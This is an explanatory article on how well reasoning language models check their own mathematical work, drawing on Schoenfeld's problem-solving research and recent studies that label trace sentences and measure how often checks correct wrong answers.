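# Measuring how well language models check their own mathematical reasoning, and what it means for trusting their answers

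## What self-monitoring and verification mean, and what a reasoning trace records

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. Early examples were o1, from OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This working is usually called a reasoning trace, and it can be long even when the problem is not especially hard. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split R1's solutions to 38 mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, into 3,087 sentences, or about 81 per question.

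Some sentences in a trace do the mathematics, while others comment on it, such as "Let me double-check my calculations" or "But wait, hold on." A reader who sees the first comment followed by the same result will probably trust the answer more. Whether they should depends on how good the check was at exposing errors and whether the words had much to do with how the model reached its answer. A reader can't determine either from the text alone.

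### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, based on the problem and what it has already written. A sampling rule picks one, which is added to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. It produces both the reasoning trace and the final answer this way. Unless the developers have attached a calculator or some other tool, no separate component does the mathematics.

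Each pass through the model has a fixed number of stages, which limits how many dependent calculations the model can chain together before it produces the next token. The model can get around this limit by writing intermediate results in its reasoning trace, much as a student uses scrap paper in an exam. Once "16 × 9 = 144" is in the trace, later passes can start from 144.

Users read reasoning traces to decide whether to believe an answer, and developers read them for signs that something has gone wrong. Both tend to treat a trace as an account of what the model did, but there are reasons to be careful about that even without experimental evidence. Models learn from human writing, where "let me check" generally comes just before someone checks something, so a model can produce the phrase simply because it is common at that point. Training for reasoning typically rewards correct final answers,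 which favours text that helps the model reach them, whether or not that text accurately describes the underlying calculation. Helpful text will often be accurate too, since a number that later tokens need has to be available somewhere, and the trace is one place to put it. But later tokens can also use internal results that the model calculated at earlier tokens, and nothing forces the visible text to describe those results.

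### Monitoring and verification

A solver asked how many positive whole numbers divide 3,600 exactly might start by listing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and so on. After a minute, the solver notices that the list is far from finished and that it would be easy to miss a divisor, so they stop listing and look for a method. Factorising gives 3,600 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5². A divisor can contain zero to four 2s, zero to two 3s and zero to two 5s, so there are 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 divisors. The solver then checks the factorisation by multiplying 16 × 9 × 25, which gives 3,600.

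Giving up on the list was monitoring, which means tracking whether the current approach is working and deciding whether to change it. Multiplying the factors back together was verification, which means testing whether a particular result or step is correct. A solver can be good at one and bad at the other. They might confirm every entry in the list by division without considering whether listing was sensible, or switch methods at the right moment and then miscalculate 5 × 3 × 3.

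Verification is much the easier of the two to score. The factorisation is right or it isn't. Whether a solver was wise to abandon an approach depends on what would have happened had they carried on, and with a human solver nobody gets to find out. (With a language model, researchers can at least restart the attempt from the same point and see.)

Psychologists class both self-monitoring and verification as metacognition, a term that has always been loosely defined. John Flavell's 1976 characterisation covered everything from noticing that A is harder to learn than B to feeling that one should double-check C before accepting it. Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who moved into education research, called this a "kitchen-sink definition" in *Learning to think mathematically* (1992). His earlier *What's All The Fuss About Metacognition?* (1987) had already separated two of its components, how accurately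 people describe their own thinking and how well they keep track of what they are doing. The distinction is useful for language models because a trace might describe the model's computation poorly and still belong to a well-managed solution, or the reverse.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "metacognition" even more loosely. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe metacognition as a loop between monitoring and control, but they find no agreed definition for language models. They note that the word often just means that a model reflects on its output and revises it.

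### Schoenfeld's recordings

Schoenfeld became interested in monitoring through teaching. In the 1940s the mathematician George Pólya had described strategies for solving unfamiliar problems, such as working on an easier related problem first. Mathematicians recognised these strategies at once, but nobody had managed to teach students to use them effectively. Schoenfeld found that each strategy consisted of a dozen or more narrower techniques, which students could learn. But this left students with too many techniques to try them all, a problem that Schoenfeld (2024), in *Rethinking mathematics education*, compares to having a large key ring. A person with a dozen keys can try every one, but a person with hundreds is unlikely to open the door in reasonable time that way, so how they choose matters a great deal.

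To see how people chose, Schoenfeld recorded them thinking aloud over unfamiliar problems and divided the recordings into episodes, stretches of work with a single function. The six types were reading the problem, analysing it, exploring (a looser hunt for ideas), planning, implementing and verifying. Each chart plots the episodes of a whole attempt against time. Verification has its own row on these charts, whereas monitoring is shown on a mathematician's chart by small triangles, each marking a remark about how the solution was going.

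Li and colleagues later added monitoring as a seventh category when they adapted the scheme to label sentences in model traces. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) extends this labeling to a broader comparison. The monitoring category includes hesitation as well as self-monitoring, so "But wait, hold on" qualifies on its own. Schoenfeld used the term more strictly, to mean assessing progress and acting on the assessment. A bare "wait" shows at most that a reassessment could follow.

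The typical student chart shows two students who read the problem, quickly chose an approach, and kept at it for the full twenty minutes despite clear signs that it wasn't working. When asked afterwards how the approach would have helped, they couldn't say. Schoenfeld had more than a hundred videotapes of high-school and college students working on unfamiliar problems, and the 1992 chapter reports that roughly 60 percent of the attempts were like this. The students made a quick decision and then would "pursue that direction come hell or high water", which guaranteed failure if the decision was wrong and nobody reconsidered it.

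The mathematician spent more than half of the available time making sense of a difficult two-part problem. At one point he said, "Hmm. I don't know exactly where to start here," and then analyzed the problem for two minutes. He had fewer of the relevant facts at hand than most of the students did, and he came up with plenty of bad leads. But he dropped them and solved the problem, which the vast majority of the students failed to do.

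Schoenfeld's course tried to teach the habit. For about a third of class time, students worked in small groups while Schoenfeld went round asking what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it, and how it would help. Students took most of a semester to start asking themselves these questions. After the course, fewer than 20 percent of attempts were of the stubborn kind, and more attempts succeeded. One pair made two bad starts and spent eight and a half minutes on complicated computation in the second. They then stopped, discarded the work, and soon found a solution.

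The course also taught problem-solving techniques and changed what students believed about mathematics, so monitoring cannot account for all of the improvement. Schoenfeld (2013), in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice*, lists further limits: the sessions were short, the researcher chose the problems, and there was little social interaction. Rott's *Process regulation in problem solving*, a later study of fifth-graders, provides further support. It reports a strong correlation between missing regulation and failure, though this could arise partly because pupils who know less mathematics also regulate less. Together, the studies support the fairly modest claim that solvers do not always use the relevant mathematics they know, and that a solver who never reconsiders will stay with the first idea that came to mind.

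### Three questions about a check

Schoenfeld's stubborn students failed because they did not stop to reconsider. Reasoning models freely write "wait" and "let me check", so the same diagnosis does not directly apply to them. People often confuse three questions about models: whether the trace contains checking, whether the checking catches errors, and whether the written steps produced the answer.

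To find out whether a trace contains checking, someone has to read it and label its sentences. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence is a check, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means the labellers agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. If two labellers agree on 80 percent of sentences and would agree on 50 percent by chance, their kappa is 0.6.

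Repeated checking can still miss an error. Goos (2002), in *Understanding Metacognitive Failure*, recorded two Australian school students, Rhys and Sean, as they worked out the area of a Koch snowflake, a figure made by repeatedly adding smaller triangles to the sides of a larger one. Sean had taken the base of a small triangle to be 1/6 instead of 1/3, which halved its area. The boys looked at each other's work and raised objections, and Goos coded many of their remarks as assessments of how they were carrying out the calculation. But they spent part of the exchange on whether it mattered where in the formula they did the halving (it doesn't), and about eleven minutes passed before Rhys corrected the base, an example of what Goos calls metacognitive blindness.

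Goos also separates routine monitoring, which confirms that all is well, from the reassessment that a warning sign triggers. The warning sign might be a lack of progress, which is relevant to the choice of strategy, or it might be a calculation error or a result that makes no sense. In a "metacognitive mirage", students see a difficulty that does not exist and throw out correct work. A model's checks can have similar outcomes. After a confirmatory check, the model keeps its result, while a corrective check replaces a wrong result with a right one. A model can also reject a right answer. Confirmatory checks are hard to interpret because they look the same whether there was no error or the check missed one.

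In the earlier example of counting the divisors of 3,600, the solver might slip and write 5 × 3 × 3 = 35. The solver then checks the answer by noting that 3,600 is the square of 60, that square numbers always have an odd number of divisors, and that 35 is odd. All of these statements are true, yet the wrong answer passes, as would 27 or 75. The check can only catch even answers, so it provides some evidence, but much less than a confident "so this is consistent" would suggest.

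A check is useful only if its outcome differs between right and wrong answers. When the outcome is a score, such as a confidence rating, a common summary is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for perfect separation. Liu and colleagues call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones "sensitivity". They distinguish it from calibration, which is whether answers given with, for example, 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. A model that reported 90 percent confidence in all its right answers and 80 percent in all its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC but would be very overconfident whenever it was wrong.

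Now suppose that the trace contains 35, then a recount, then 45. The trace shows a check catching an error, but the recount may not have produced the answer. The model's internal calculations may already have pointed to 45 when it wrote 35, perhaps because the same fact appeared in its training data, and it might have answered 45 without the recount. Reading the trace can't settle this. Someone has to delete the recount or alter a step and see whether the answer changes. Written steps can also produce a wrong answer, as when the model writes 35 and then answers 35 because of what it wrote.

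### What "faithful" can mean

Researchers discuss this last question under the heading of faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, but they use the word in several ways. Sometimes it means causal dependence, so that a trace is faithful if changing its steps would change the answer. Sometimes it means disclosure. For example, if a model uses a hint in the prompt but leaves it out of the written derivation, the trace is unfaithful in this sense, even if the answer did depend on the derivation. In a weaker sense, a trace is faithful if the stated answer follows from the written steps, which a reader can check without knowing how the model works internally. Liu and colleagues also apply the word to expressions of uncertainty, which are faithful if they match the model's actual confidence.

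So a claim that a model's reasoning is "unfaithful" is hard to interpret without knowing which test it failed. These properties are also distinct from correctness, since a trace can faithfully reflect a mistake, and a model can write a flawless derivation of an answer it reached some other way. The difference matters little to a reader who can follow the divisor argument and confirm each line, because that reader can judge the derivation directly. It matters much more to a reader who can't, and who relies on the trace as evidence that the model has already done the checking.

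## Labelling each sentence of a trace by its function

The most direct way to measure how much checking a trace contains is to label each sentence by its function and count the labels. Li and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-R1 using Schoenfeld's episodes, and *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* extended the method to 15 models under the name ThinkARM. The counts are a fairly good description of what models write, but much weaker evidence about whether the checks work.

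### From sentences to shares

Two members of Li's team each labelled five R1 solutions using a draft guidebook, rewrote the definitions they had trouble with, and then trained three people to label the rest. They labelled whole paragraphs as well as sentences, because a sentence that announces a plan can appear within a long passage of checking. ThinkARM drops the paragraph labels and adds an eighth sentence label, "answering", for sentences that state a result for the whole problem.

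The guidebook gives a definition and some typical phrases for each label. "Next, we will" suggests planning, "maybe we can try" suggests exploring, and "let me double-check" suggests verifying. Labellers also have to read the surrounding text, since the same calculation might carry out a plan or test an earlier result. Here is an invented trace for finding the last digit of 7⁸², labelled by these rules.

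| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The problem asks for the last digit of 7⁸². | Reading |
| The last digit of each power depends only on the last digit of the one before. | Analysing |
| Maybe the last digits repeat. | Exploring |
| Hmm, let me think. | Monitoring |
| Next, I will list the first few powers. | Planning |
| They end in 7, 9, 3, 1, and then 7 again. | Implementing |
| Since 82 = 4 × 20 + 2, the last digit is the second in the cycle, which is 9. | Implementing |
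| So the answer is 9. | Answering |
| Let me double-check: 7² = 49, which does end in 9. | Verifying |

Only two of the nine sentences are labelled implementing, but they contain 31 of the 89 words (counting each number and symbol as a word), or 35 percent. ThinkARM also measures each label's share by length, but in tokens, so one long check can count for more than several short ones. It also counts transitions, or how often one label follows another. In this trace, exploring is followed by monitoring once, and answering is followed by verifying once.

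Suppose the model had divided wrongly, written 82 = 4 × 20 + 3, and answered 3. It could then have checked that 7³ = 343, which ends in 3. Every label would be the same, but the answer would be wrong. The check would have missed the error because it tested only the easy part of the argument and not the division.

### How reliable the labels are

ThinkARM covers 1,500 responses to 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. That comes to 410,991 sentences, far too many for people to label, so a language model did it. GPT-5 received the guidebook, the problem and the sentences it had already labelled, and had to give a short reason for each new label. The researchers chose it after comparing four models with human labels on solutions to nine of the problems. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 86 percent of sentences, with a kappa of 0.83. (The paper puts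 this test set at 7,067 sentences, although its table of errors adds up to 7,799.)

The agreement is good but varies by label. According to the table of errors, GPT-5 found 87 percent of the sentences that people had labelled as verifying, but only 72 percent of those labelled as monitoring. About a fifth of the sentences it called verifying had a different human label, most often implementing or analysing. It overcounted verifying sentences by 9 percent.

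Weaker labellers can do much worse. In the earlier R1 study, GPT-4.1 labelled about 28 percent of sentences as verifying, while people labelled about 20 percent. The guidebook raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on sentences from 60 to 68 percent, and it reached 81 percent on the subset that Li and colleagues used to compare labelling methods. Any claim that a model spends a quarter of its trace checking should come with a table of the labeller's mistakes.

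ThinkARM compares a machine's labels with people's but does not report how well the people agreed with one another. Other projects report high agreement. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) sorts steps into the six levels of a classification that teachers use, from remembering to creating. Two people labelled 1,633 steps independently and reached a kappa of 0.89. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which labels the links between steps as well as the steps themselves, reports similarly high agreement among its four human labellers. These figures show that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not whether the definitions identify anything important about the reasoning.

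### What reasoning models write that other models don't

This table gives the ThinkARM shares for some of the models, as percentages of the tokens in their responses to the Omni-MATH problems. Reading and answering make up the rest.

| Model | Analysing | Planning | Implementing | Exploring | Verifying | Monitoring | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8 | 5.7 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 9,250 |
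| QwQ-32B | 24.5 | 6.3 | 35.7 | 14.0 | 11.1 | 2.1 | 12,504 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 25.6 | 7.8 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 12,931 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 13.0 | 6.8 | 65.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 2,649 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 13.0 | 40.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 690 |
| o3-mini, final response only | 31.9 | 8.0 | 35.3 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1,027 |

Verifying makes up 9 to 12 percent of the text from the seven reasoning models with visible traces, and exploring makes up 9 to 14 percent. For the five models that answer without a reasoning trace, verifying makes up 3 to 5 percent and exploring under 3 percent. Qwen3-32B gives the cleanest comparison because reasoning can be switched on or off in the same model. It writes an average of 1,363 tokens of verifying per problem with reasoning on and 91 with reasoning off.

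Reasoning models also distribute these activities differently over the trace. Analysis and planning are most common early on, implementation peaks in the middle, and verification rises steadily towards the end. Reasoning models often alternate between exploration and monitoring, whereas models without a reasoning trace mostly move forward from one step to the next.

The 4.7 percent for o3-mini in the last row of the table is almost no evidence of how much the model checks, because OpenAI does not show its reasoning and the researchers could label only the polished response that users see. The same is true of o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three look much like the models that don't reason, as one would expect from a final write-up. In the open models, the loops between exploring and monitoring are among the patterns that best separate the reasoning from the final answer that follows it.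 Zoumpoulidi and colleagues likewise found that final outputs compress the kinds of thinking present in the reasoning. All 15 models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well have different profiles.

The contrast is sharper on easier problems. The researchers ran four models on 50 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B wrote no exploring or verifying, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote no exploring and about 1 percent verifying. With reasoning on, 56 percent of Qwen3-32B's text was verifying, compared with only 8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model. Only one model in this small sample checked easy problems heavily, so the behavior should not be attributed to reasoning models in general.

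The share varies even for a single model. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave reasoning models the same problems alone and in other settings, such as after a long stretch of irrelevant text or as one part of a larger task. In the other settings, the traces were up to 74 percent shorter and double-checking was less common. A share measured on isolated benchmark problems may not hold when a user asks the same question halfway through a long conversation.

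### Do models skip analysis and planning?

Models without a reasoning trace write very little text that explores or verifies, but they do write plans, so the labels only partly support reading the GSM8K figures as evidence that these models rush into calculation without thinking. GPT-4o spends 13 percent of its text on planning, a higher share than any of the seven open reasoning models, though this is 89 tokens against R1's 524. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B with reasoning off spends 23 percent on planning and 2 percent on analysing.

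That 2 percent may mean the model skipped analysis, but a two-step word problem about prices doesn't need much, and a model can settle on a method in its internal calculations without writing anything down. The planning label is also fairly loose, because a sentence that announces the next step counts as planning even if the model, like Schoenfeld's students, never compared that step with an alternative. To show that missing analysis causes errors, someone would have to add the analysis and see whether the errors went away.

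Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, come closer to this. Their scheme has eleven families of labels for the mathematical strategy in use, such as working backwards, splitting into cases or trying a simpler problem. They first asked whether models stick with a familiar method when a problem changes. For this they used MATH-Perturb, a set of altered competition problems with two variants of each original, both worded much like it. The simple variant can be solved with the original approach, while the hard variant needs a new one.

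All six models did worse on the hard variants than on the simple ones, and they changed their mix of strategies more. Qwen3-8B got 94 percent correct on the simple variants and 84 percent on the hard ones. The difference between its strategies on the original problem and on the variant, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), was 0.043 for the simple variants and 0.066 for the hard ones. The shift was already visible in the opening steps. These differences are small, and a new mix of strategies can still be the wrong one, but they count against the idea that the models simply replay a memorised approach even when the problem changes.

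Song's team then trained two versions of each of three models on competition mathematics, using a different prompt for each version. With the first prompt, the model had to state its goal and subgoals before solving. With the second, it also had to pick one of the eleven strategies before each major step and explain why it applied. The team tested both versions without either prompt. The second version scored higher for all three models, by 1.1 to 7.0 percentage points averaged over five test sets.

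The biggest gain came from a model that plan-only training seems to have made worse. It averaged 46.9 percent before training, 42.8 percent after training with plans alone, and 49.8 percent after training with plans and strategies. The plan-only scores varied a lot between training runs, so the drop may be partly due to chance. Plan-only training slightly improved the other two models. If this result holds up, whether a model writes a plan is a poor guide to how well it has thought about its approach, and a label that records only whether planning occurs will miss most of what is important.

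### Which sequences go with right answers

ThinkARM's most interesting result concerns what happens after a model explores. The researchers took 500 traces from five reasoning models, 100 per model, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether the answer is right. The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of a right answer, each x is a feature of the trace and each w is the weight on that feature. The features are the 64 possible transitions between the eight labels, the share of each label, and overall measures of length. A penalty on large weights, known as the lasso, pushes the less useful ones to zero. Since the researchers rescaled all the features to have the same spread, the weights are comparable. A weight of +0.41 means that one standard deviation more of that feature multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.5, if everything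 else stays the same.

| Feature of the trace | Weight | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring, then monitoring | +0.41 | 1.51 |
| Exploring, then analysing | +0.31 | 1.36 |
| Answering, then verifying | +0.22 | 1.25 |
| Share of verifying | +0.21 | 1.23 |
| Exploring, then answering | −0.41 | 0.66 |
| Exploring, then verifying | −0.45 | 0.64 |
| Share of exploring | −0.54 | 0.58 |

The penalty for going straight from exploring to answering makes sense, since the model has stated a guess as its result. It is more surprising that going straight from exploring to verifying also carries a penalty. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* explains this as checking too early, before the model has made a loose idea definite enough to test. On this reading, good solvers respond to uncertainty by returning to analysis.

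This explanation is reasonable and resembles what Schoenfeld saw in his mathematician. But the feature with the largest positive weight amounts to a guess followed by something like "Hmm" or "Wait", because the monitoring label mostly captures such interjections. The interjection itself can hardly explain that weight. It may mark the places where the model drops an idea and thinks again, which would fit the positive weight (+0.28) on monitoring followed by analysing.

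There are also statistical reasons for caution. The paper reports no accuracy on held-out traces and no division into training and test sets, so readers cannot tell how well the formula would predict new answers. The formula retains 50 non-zero weights for only 500 traces. Those traces come from 100 problems, each attempted by all five models, so they are far from independent. The authors call the regression a diagnostic case study, which seems fair, since it is a source of hypotheses.

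### Problem difficulty

The regression has no feature for the difficulty of the problem, so difficulty alone could produce the pattern. For example, suppose that 90 of 100 traces on easy problems are right, compared with 30 of 100 on hard problems, and that every easy trace goes from exploring to verifying twice while every hard trace does so ten times. Within each type of problem, the number of these moves is unrelated to success, but across all 200 traces, the right ones average 4 moves and the wrong ones average 9.

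Models check more on harder problems when they solve them correctly. *TRACES* (2026), a study of when to stop a model's reasoning early, counted checking and concluding steps in solutions to MATH500, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The number of these steps before the ideal stopping point rose with difficulty in correct solutions but had no clear relation to difficulty in incorrect ones.

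A better test compares attempts at the same problem. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Without a guidebook, a program grouped common three-word sentence openings by similarity of meaning, which produced seven groups. One contains "let me think" and "let me check", and another "wait", "wait no" and "wait let me". The researchers then trained a classifier on the sequence of groups in each trace and tested it on problems it had not seen.

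Among attempts at the same problem, the classifier scored a right attempt higher than a wrong one about 70 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.70). On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the AUROC was 0.80. Counting the "wait" sentences gave 0.60 overall, and asking the model that wrote the trace to judge its own reasoning gave 0.51, which is about chance. So the way a trace unfolds carries some information about correctness, even with difficulty held constant.

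Some of that information may be about which model wrote the trace. The attempts at each problem come from different models, some stronger than others, and a related classifier that also used the sentence openings identified the model correctly 80 percent of the time. A classifier that recognised the style of a strong model would do fairly well at this task without detecting anything about the reasoning.

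The same data suggest that a model's hesitation is some reason to doubt its answer to an easy problem but is uninformative on a hard one. On easy problems, which more than two thirds of the models solved, confident forward steps exceeded tentative ones by 44 percentage points in correct traces but by only 8 in wrong traces. On hard problems, which fewer than a third of the models solved, the gap was 30 points in correct traces and 35 in wrong ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison left out the mathematics benchmarks, which had too few hard problems.

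*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) controls for the model as well, by comparing right and wrong traces that one model wrote for the same logic problem. In all three models tested, wrong traces had a higher density of backtracking. Most other differences varied from model to model. For example, wrong traces contained less verification in one model, but the effect was weak or reversed in the other two. This variation makes it less likely that there is a general rule by which certain sequences of labels signal a right answer.

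### What counts as a check depends on the scheme

These schemes label the word "wait" differently. ThinkARM labels it as monitoring if it stands alone, while ReasonOps labels it as backtracking. Song and colleagues divide traces into longer units, each with one mathematical purpose, and merge short sentences like "Wait" into their neighbours, so the word has no label of its own. ReasonOps has no group for verifying, and puts "let me verify" in the same group as "let me think". Other schemes are finer, such as one by Kargupta and colleagues (2025) with 28 categories.

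Figures from different schemes therefore shouldn't be compared directly. ThinkARM labels 11 percent of tokens as verifying for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its traces), and 12 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues, who count steps instead of tokens and used easier problems, put evaluation at 21 and 14 percent for the same two models, so the smaller model checks more than the larger one by their measure but slightly less by ThinkARM's.

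Labels based on wording can also make small corrections look like changes of direction, because a model that writes "wait" may be about to abandon its whole approach or may only be rechecking a detail. *ReasonOps* used a language model to read 1,294 backtracking passages from science questions. In 85 percent of them, the model that wrote the passage was rechecking a single calculation or fact, and in under 2 percent it gave up its strategy. Most of what looks like monitoring in Schoenfeld's sense is closer to verifying a detail.

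The ReasoningFlow graphs show a similar pattern, with more detail about what each check refers to. Traces contained an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps and 6.1 of the final answer. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 84 percent of the corrected versions were right, compared with 64 percent of the originals. Of the steps that reasoning models commented on favourably, 78 percent were correct, compared with 66 percent of those they expressed uncertainty about and 46 percent of those they expressed doubt about or disagreement with.

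Phrases like "that looks right" therefore carry some information. But the 78 percent figure relies on another language model's judgement of which steps were correct, and it is not high for work that a model has just approved. Lee and colleagues also found that the links between steps in the text poorly match the measured influence of one step on another, so labelling a sentence as a check doesn't show whether it affected what followed.

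### What shorter traces leave out

Long traces take a lot of computation, and developers have found several ways to train models to write less. If checking is mostly padding, it should be a good thing to cut. ThinkARM compared a small distilled version of R1 with three models that other researchers had trained from it to be more concise. One method, L1, rewards right answers that keep to a length the user asks for. Another, ThinkPrune, trains the model under a token limit. The third, by Arora and Zanette, teaches the model to match its effort to the problem.

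All three methods cut checking by a larger percentage than the trace as a whole. L1 shortened responses by 75 percent and verifying text by 85 percent. For ThinkPrune the reductions were 59 and 70 percent, and for Arora and Zanette's method they were 46 and 53 percent. L1 in particular lost the loops in which a model analyses, checks and analyses again. The comparison doesn't show how many errors the model caught in those loops, so we can't tell whether losing them did harm.

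Other results suggest that models can hesitate much less without losing accuracy. *ExpThink* (2026) presents a training method that cut words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" by 79 percent and the number of steps by 63 percent, while raising accuracy from 50.3 to 52.3 percent. Most of those words can't have been essential. However, accuracy may have fallen on some problems even though the average rose, and the training may have improved the model's first attempts enough to make up for lost corrections.

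Some developers try to remove only the unnecessary checks. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) bases the training penalty on how much of the trace comes after the first correct answer, so the penalty doesn't apply to the work of fixing an earlier wrong answer. The design is sensible, but it relies on an answer key. The model has no key to show whether its first answer is right before it checks, so a penalty on confirmatory checks could also discourage some corrective ones.

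Training can shorten a model's responses without cutting checking more than everything else. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) trained four models to predict, partway through a trace, how confident they were in their current answer, with no reward for brevity. Responses became 10 to 19 percent shorter on average, with no significant change in accuracy, and the mix of episodes stayed much the same.

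## Counting whether checks change the answer

Labeling a step "verifying" doesn't show whether the check changed the model's answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *First Try Matters* by finding and scoring every answer a model proposes in its trace. They found that checks rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one. However, the answers were usually right before the model checked them, so most checks had no wrong answer to fix.

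### Following the answer through a trace

Kang's team gave a language model each problem and its line-numbered trace and had it list every line that states an answer. This extractor only has to identify the quantity the problem asks for, not solve the problem, and it may take one trivial step to compute that quantity from a line. For example, if the problem asks for m + n for a result of the form m√n, and a line gives 36√2, the extractor records 38. A separate program then compares each recorded answer with the answer key. Four people reviewed 426 extracted answers from 100 traces and accepted 94 percent of them.

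Any two neighbouring answers in a trace then fall into one of five types. The examples below use the earlier divisor problem, where the right answer is 45.

| Change | Example | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 45, then 45 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 35, then 35 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to right | 35, then 45 | Corrective |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 35, then 36 | Neither |
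| Right to wrong | 45, then 35 | Neither |

Everything between two neighbouring answers counts as a check, even if the model spends it deriving the result again by another method.

The study covers eight models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the easier AMC competition, Olympiad Bench and MATH500. Each model produced 3,427 rollouts, or complete sampled solutions. The two AIME benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the researchers sampled each problem 32 times. These 60 problems account for 56 percent of the rollouts.

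Over 90 percent of the checks confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models under 2 percent corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also checked more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B stated an answer 6.9 times per trace on MATH500, where it was nearly always right, and 3.7 times on AIME 2025.

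*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) gives a similar estimate for five other reasoning models, which wrote 41 to 52 percent of their tokens after first reaching their final answer. The paper calls this text redundant, but that judgement is made in hindsight, since nobody knows an answer is final until the model has finished checking it.

### Why a small share of corrections can mislead

Checks that rarely correct an answer aren't necessarily superficial, because many of them have no error to fix. Suppose a model writes 100 traces, 20 of which have a wrong first answer. It checks each first answer three times and corrects 3 of the wrong ones. Only 3 of its 300 checks, or 1 percent, are corrective, but its correction rate (the share of wrong first answers that later checking puts right) is 3 out of 20, or 15 percent. Even if a perfect checker fixed all 20 errors, less than 7 percent of its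 checks would be corrective, because the other 280 would have nothing to fix.

If a model corrects each error at most once, the two measures are related as follows:

corrective share = (share of first answers that are wrong × correction rate) ÷ checks per trace

So the corrective share falls when a model's first answers improve. It also falls when the model adds checks to problems it has already solved, even if it is as good at catching errors as before.

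The next table applies this to some of Kang's results. The "highest possible share" is what the corrective share would be if the model fixed every wrong first answer once. The net correction rate is the rise in accuracy after the first answer, divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. It is net because right answers that the model changes to wrong ones cancel out some of its corrections.

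| Model and benchmark | First answers right | Final answers right | Checks per trace | Highest possible corrective share | Net correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, MATH500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 5.3 | 0.9% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 5.9 | 1.3% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 2.7 | 12% | 9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 33.1% | 34.3% | 2.9 | 23% | 2% |

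DeepSeek-R1-0528 (a later version of R1) had so few errors to fix on MATH500 that its corrective share could hardly have exceeded 1 percent however well it checked, yet it recovered a net two thirds of them. The distilled Llama model had plenty of errors to fix on AIME 2025 and recovered about 2 percent of them. A corrective share under 2 percent is therefore compatible with both high and low recovery rates. Across all five benchmarks, the eight models have net correction rates of roughly 7 to 19 percent.

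The MATH500 rates are probably too high. Only 5 to 8 percent of these two models' first answers are wrong there, and an extractor that errs 6 percent of the time could account for many of them. If the extractor records an intermediate result as the first answer, the real first answer looks like a correction. It also counts a tentative "So the answer is 5?" as an answer, although the model may still be working.

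Another of Kang's experiments gives an estimate that depends less on the extractor. The researchers trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it stated an answer. Stopping early cut token use by 30 percent, but the share of wrong answers rose from 15.3 to 19.1 percent, averaged over the five benchmarks. Letting the model continue therefore corrected about a fifth of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong. The detector makes mistakes too, but the result is close to the 19 percent that the extracted answers give for the same model. The checks leave most errors uncorrected, but they do improve accuracy.

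### Corrections and losses in other studies

Calculating a correction rate requires the number of wrong first answers, which many studies don't report. *REIN* (2026), which presents a method for getting models to revise or withhold unreliable answers, reports it. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong first answers, a correction rate of 11.0 percent, and changed 22 of 2,454 right ones to wrong, or 0.9 percent. Dividing the 82 corrections by all 3,201 first answers would give 2.6 percent and make reflection look nearly useless.

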